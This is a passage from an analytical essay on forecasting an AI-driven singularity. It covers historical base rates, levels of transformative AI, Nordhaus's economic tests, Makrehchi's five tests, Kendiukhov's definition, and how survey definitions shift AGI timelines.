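The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest. Both ways of counting draw on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who rank farming and industry highest and also list five technological transformations since 1770, from the large-scale use of coal to the merging of computers with telecommunications. Adding fire lowers the estimate because it lengthens the period far more than it raises the count.

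Makrehchi, who thinks history contains no true singularities, would put the count at zero. The formula would then give a chance of zero, even though an event that has never happened may still be possible. Laplace's rule of succession, a common remedy, adds one to the number of events and two to the number of periods. Makrehchi's list of near misses starts with writing, about 52 centuries ago, so the rule gives a chance of 1/54, or 1.9%, per century. That is slightly more than the estimate from two events in 12,000 years.

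Starting the count in 1770 also creates a bias, because one of the counted events happened that year. Leaving that event out lowers the chance from 86% to 79%.

The assumption of a constant rate is the weakest part of the calculation, because change came faster after each of these transitions. One alternative is to measure time in doublings of the economy. Robin Hanson counts 26 doublings and two jumps to faster growth, or one jump for every 13 doublings. At one doubling every 15 years, the next century would contain between six and seven doublings, and the chance of another jump would be about 40%. Estimates based on the same two events can therefore range from 0.1% to 40%.

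This base rate is too rough to predict a date, but it is a reason not to assume that growth will stay steady. Someone who assumed that in 1700 would have been badly wrong about the next two centuries. Coefficient Giving makes a similar point in reply to people who dismiss high estimates for AI. It argues that strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100 would rule out explosive growth this century, but concludes that economists don't have such reasons.

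### Levels of transformative AI

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone offer a replacement for vague talk of human-level machines. They use the term transformative AI, which lets people discuss very large effects without deciding whether a machine thinks like a human. Others had defined it by comparison with the farming or industrial revolutions, or as AI that brings radical changes in wealth or power, without saying what would count. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore distinguish three levels:

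| Level | What changes in a practically irreversible way | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One part of society, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important parts of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The same, with radical changes in measures of human progress and well-being | The farming and industrial revolutions |

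All three levels require irreversibility but not surprise or speed, so they are easier to apply than the full notion of a singularity. They also allow for the possibility that AI changes the world as much as electricity did and nothing more dramatic happens.

The definitions cover any AI with the "potential" to cause such change, and people could argue for decades about whether a system has that potential. A forecaster would instead have to ask whether the change has happened. The highest level also has no numerical threshold, so observers could disagree about whether a change in well-being was radical.

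The term "transformative AI" still causes confusion. Coefficient Giving cites an estimate of about 50% for transformative AI by 2050 and 80% by 2100. In that discussion, 3% growth until 2100 would mean it had not arrived. Electricity never brought explosive growth, so the estimate is about something much closer to the radical level than to electricity.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) defines a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, fast enough for an economy to double in less than four years. He then asks what signs would appear in economic data beforehand.

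Cheap computing doesn't speed up the whole economy by itself. A bakery with free computers still needs flour. The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another when prices change. If the elasticity between labour and information capital (computers, software and the like) is below 1, labour remains the bottleneck and faster computers matter less and less. If it is above 1, growth takes off:

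1. Information capital improves at a steady rate, h, and producers use it in place of labour.
2. Capital's share of income approaches 100%, and output Y becomes proportional to the amount of capital K multiplied by its quality.
3. People save a fraction s of output and invest it in more capital, so output grows at a rate of h + s × Y/K.
4. Because quality keeps improving, Y/K also grows at the rate h. The growth rate therefore keeps rising without limit.

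In a simulation with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth explodes after about 70 years. Wages also rise sharply, even though workers' share of income falls almost to zero.

Nordhaus looked for six signs of this process in American data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
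| Productivity growth rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Falling slowly | Negative |
| Information capital a growing share of all capital | Growing, though computers' own share had lately fallen | Positive |
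| Hidden gains from computing showing up in other industries | No broad rise in their productivity | Negative |

He also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that were quickly becoming cheaper. If anything, consumers were shifting away from these goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year.

In Nordhaus's simulations, economic growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. The share was around 40%, so if it rose by half a percentage point a year, it would reach 80% in about 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level. Nordhaus concludes that the singularity is not near.

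A straight-line projection is a strange way to date a process that speeds up in his own model. The answer also depends on the starting year. From 1990, capital's share rose by only about 0.2 points a year, and at that rate it would need some 200 years. More importantly, the tests could detect only a singularity that built up slowly in national statistics. If AI began to improve itself rapidly inside a few companies, capital's share of American income might not change until late in the process.

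Nordhaus published a journal version in 2021. An Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists six tests from the paper. Two of them are not in the table above: whether capital goods are quickly becoming cheaper and whether wage growth is speeding up. Neither test pointed to a singularity.

One participant thought the tests made a singularity before 2100 less likely than not, but still saw a meaningful chance of one soon. The same discussion compared Nordhaus with David Roodman, whose model puts the median date of an explosion at 2047. A commenter argued that periods of slow growth tend to persist, so the recent slowdown should delay Roodman's date by at least 20 to 40 years, to 2067 or later, which is still well before Nordhaus's.

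### Makrehchi's five tests

Makrehchi proposes five tests that cover more than the economy. Each is meant to show whether AI is developing like an ordinary technology or departing from the usual pattern.

| Test | Ordinary technology | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Forecastability | Simple trends keep predicting how well AI performs | Predictions suddenly fail in many fields |
| Self-improvement | People oversee the improvement of AI | AI substantially improves its own training or use without human oversight |
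| Governance | Audits and incident reports reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight |
| Resources | Computing power, energy and data limit progress | These limits disappear |
| Absorption | Jobs, schools and laws adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months |

These tests would be useful for spotting trouble early and could detect an explosion that Nordhaus's statistics would miss. They are less suitable for forecasts because Makrehchi sets no thresholds and does not say how many tests AI must fail. One person could call the July break-in at Hugging Face a failure of governance, while another could say the investigations afterwards showed that governance was working.

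The forecastability test can also give the wrong answer. If AI improved along a perfectly regular curve until it far surpassed humans, it would still count as an ordinary technology under the test. If progress unexpectedly stopped, predictions would fail in many fields, and the test would suggest a singularity.

### Infinity as a definition

Kendiukhov goes to the opposite extreme and removes all vagueness. He defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a strong one as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. Infinite intelligence would exceed any proposed threshold, even though people can disagree about how to measure intelligence and where to set the threshold.

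Observers could never confirm a strong singularity because, as Kendiukhov accepts, nothing can become infinite. Even Nordhaus's runaway economy would not qualify. Its growth rate rises without limit, but its output is finite at every date.

An exact definition doesn't produce a reliable date either. In his model, a tenfold error in estimating how far humans are ahead of machines moves the date by less than five years. The date is far more sensitive to the exponent n, which represents how strongly AI's intelligence feeds back into its own growth and which nobody has measured. His example assumes an n of 2, and AI's intelligence becomes infinite 2.2 years after it catches up with humans. At the same rate of improvement, this would take about 22 years with an n of 1.1 and more than 200 with an n of 1.01.

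### How the definition moves the date

Surveys of forecasters show how much their answers depend on the event they are asked about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers given between 20 April and 11 May by AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

One question concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined unusually carefully. A system qualifies if anyone can buy it and it meets two conditions:

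- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The question was when more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. This guarantees an answer but makes the forecast partly about the panel's opinions. The report also defines AGI inconsistently, since a footnote describes it as beating "top human performance", a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

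The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrived by then, a median date of 2050. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), not the 50% that the median date might suggest. The overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

Other questions in the same survey produced quite different pictures.

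| Target | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |
| AI is at least as important as agriculture by 2040 | 35% chance | about 32% chance |
| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |

The question about agriculture used a scale by the statistician Nate Silver, which places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040, but their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some of them apparently expect that AI, before it meets the institute's definition of AGI, will change the world as much as farming did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted people to consider this possibility.

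This dependence on definitions remains however well the forecasters are chosen, and choosing them badly adds further errors. Fisher and Severini criticise the older surveys that Nick Bostrom used in his book *Superintelligence*. Only 31% of those invited to the later survey replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised. People who attend conferences on AGI are more likely to think it is coming.

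The question about software tasks was the easiest to check. When the survey opened, the best AI system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success, and the median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes, about 18 minutes short of the year-end forecast.
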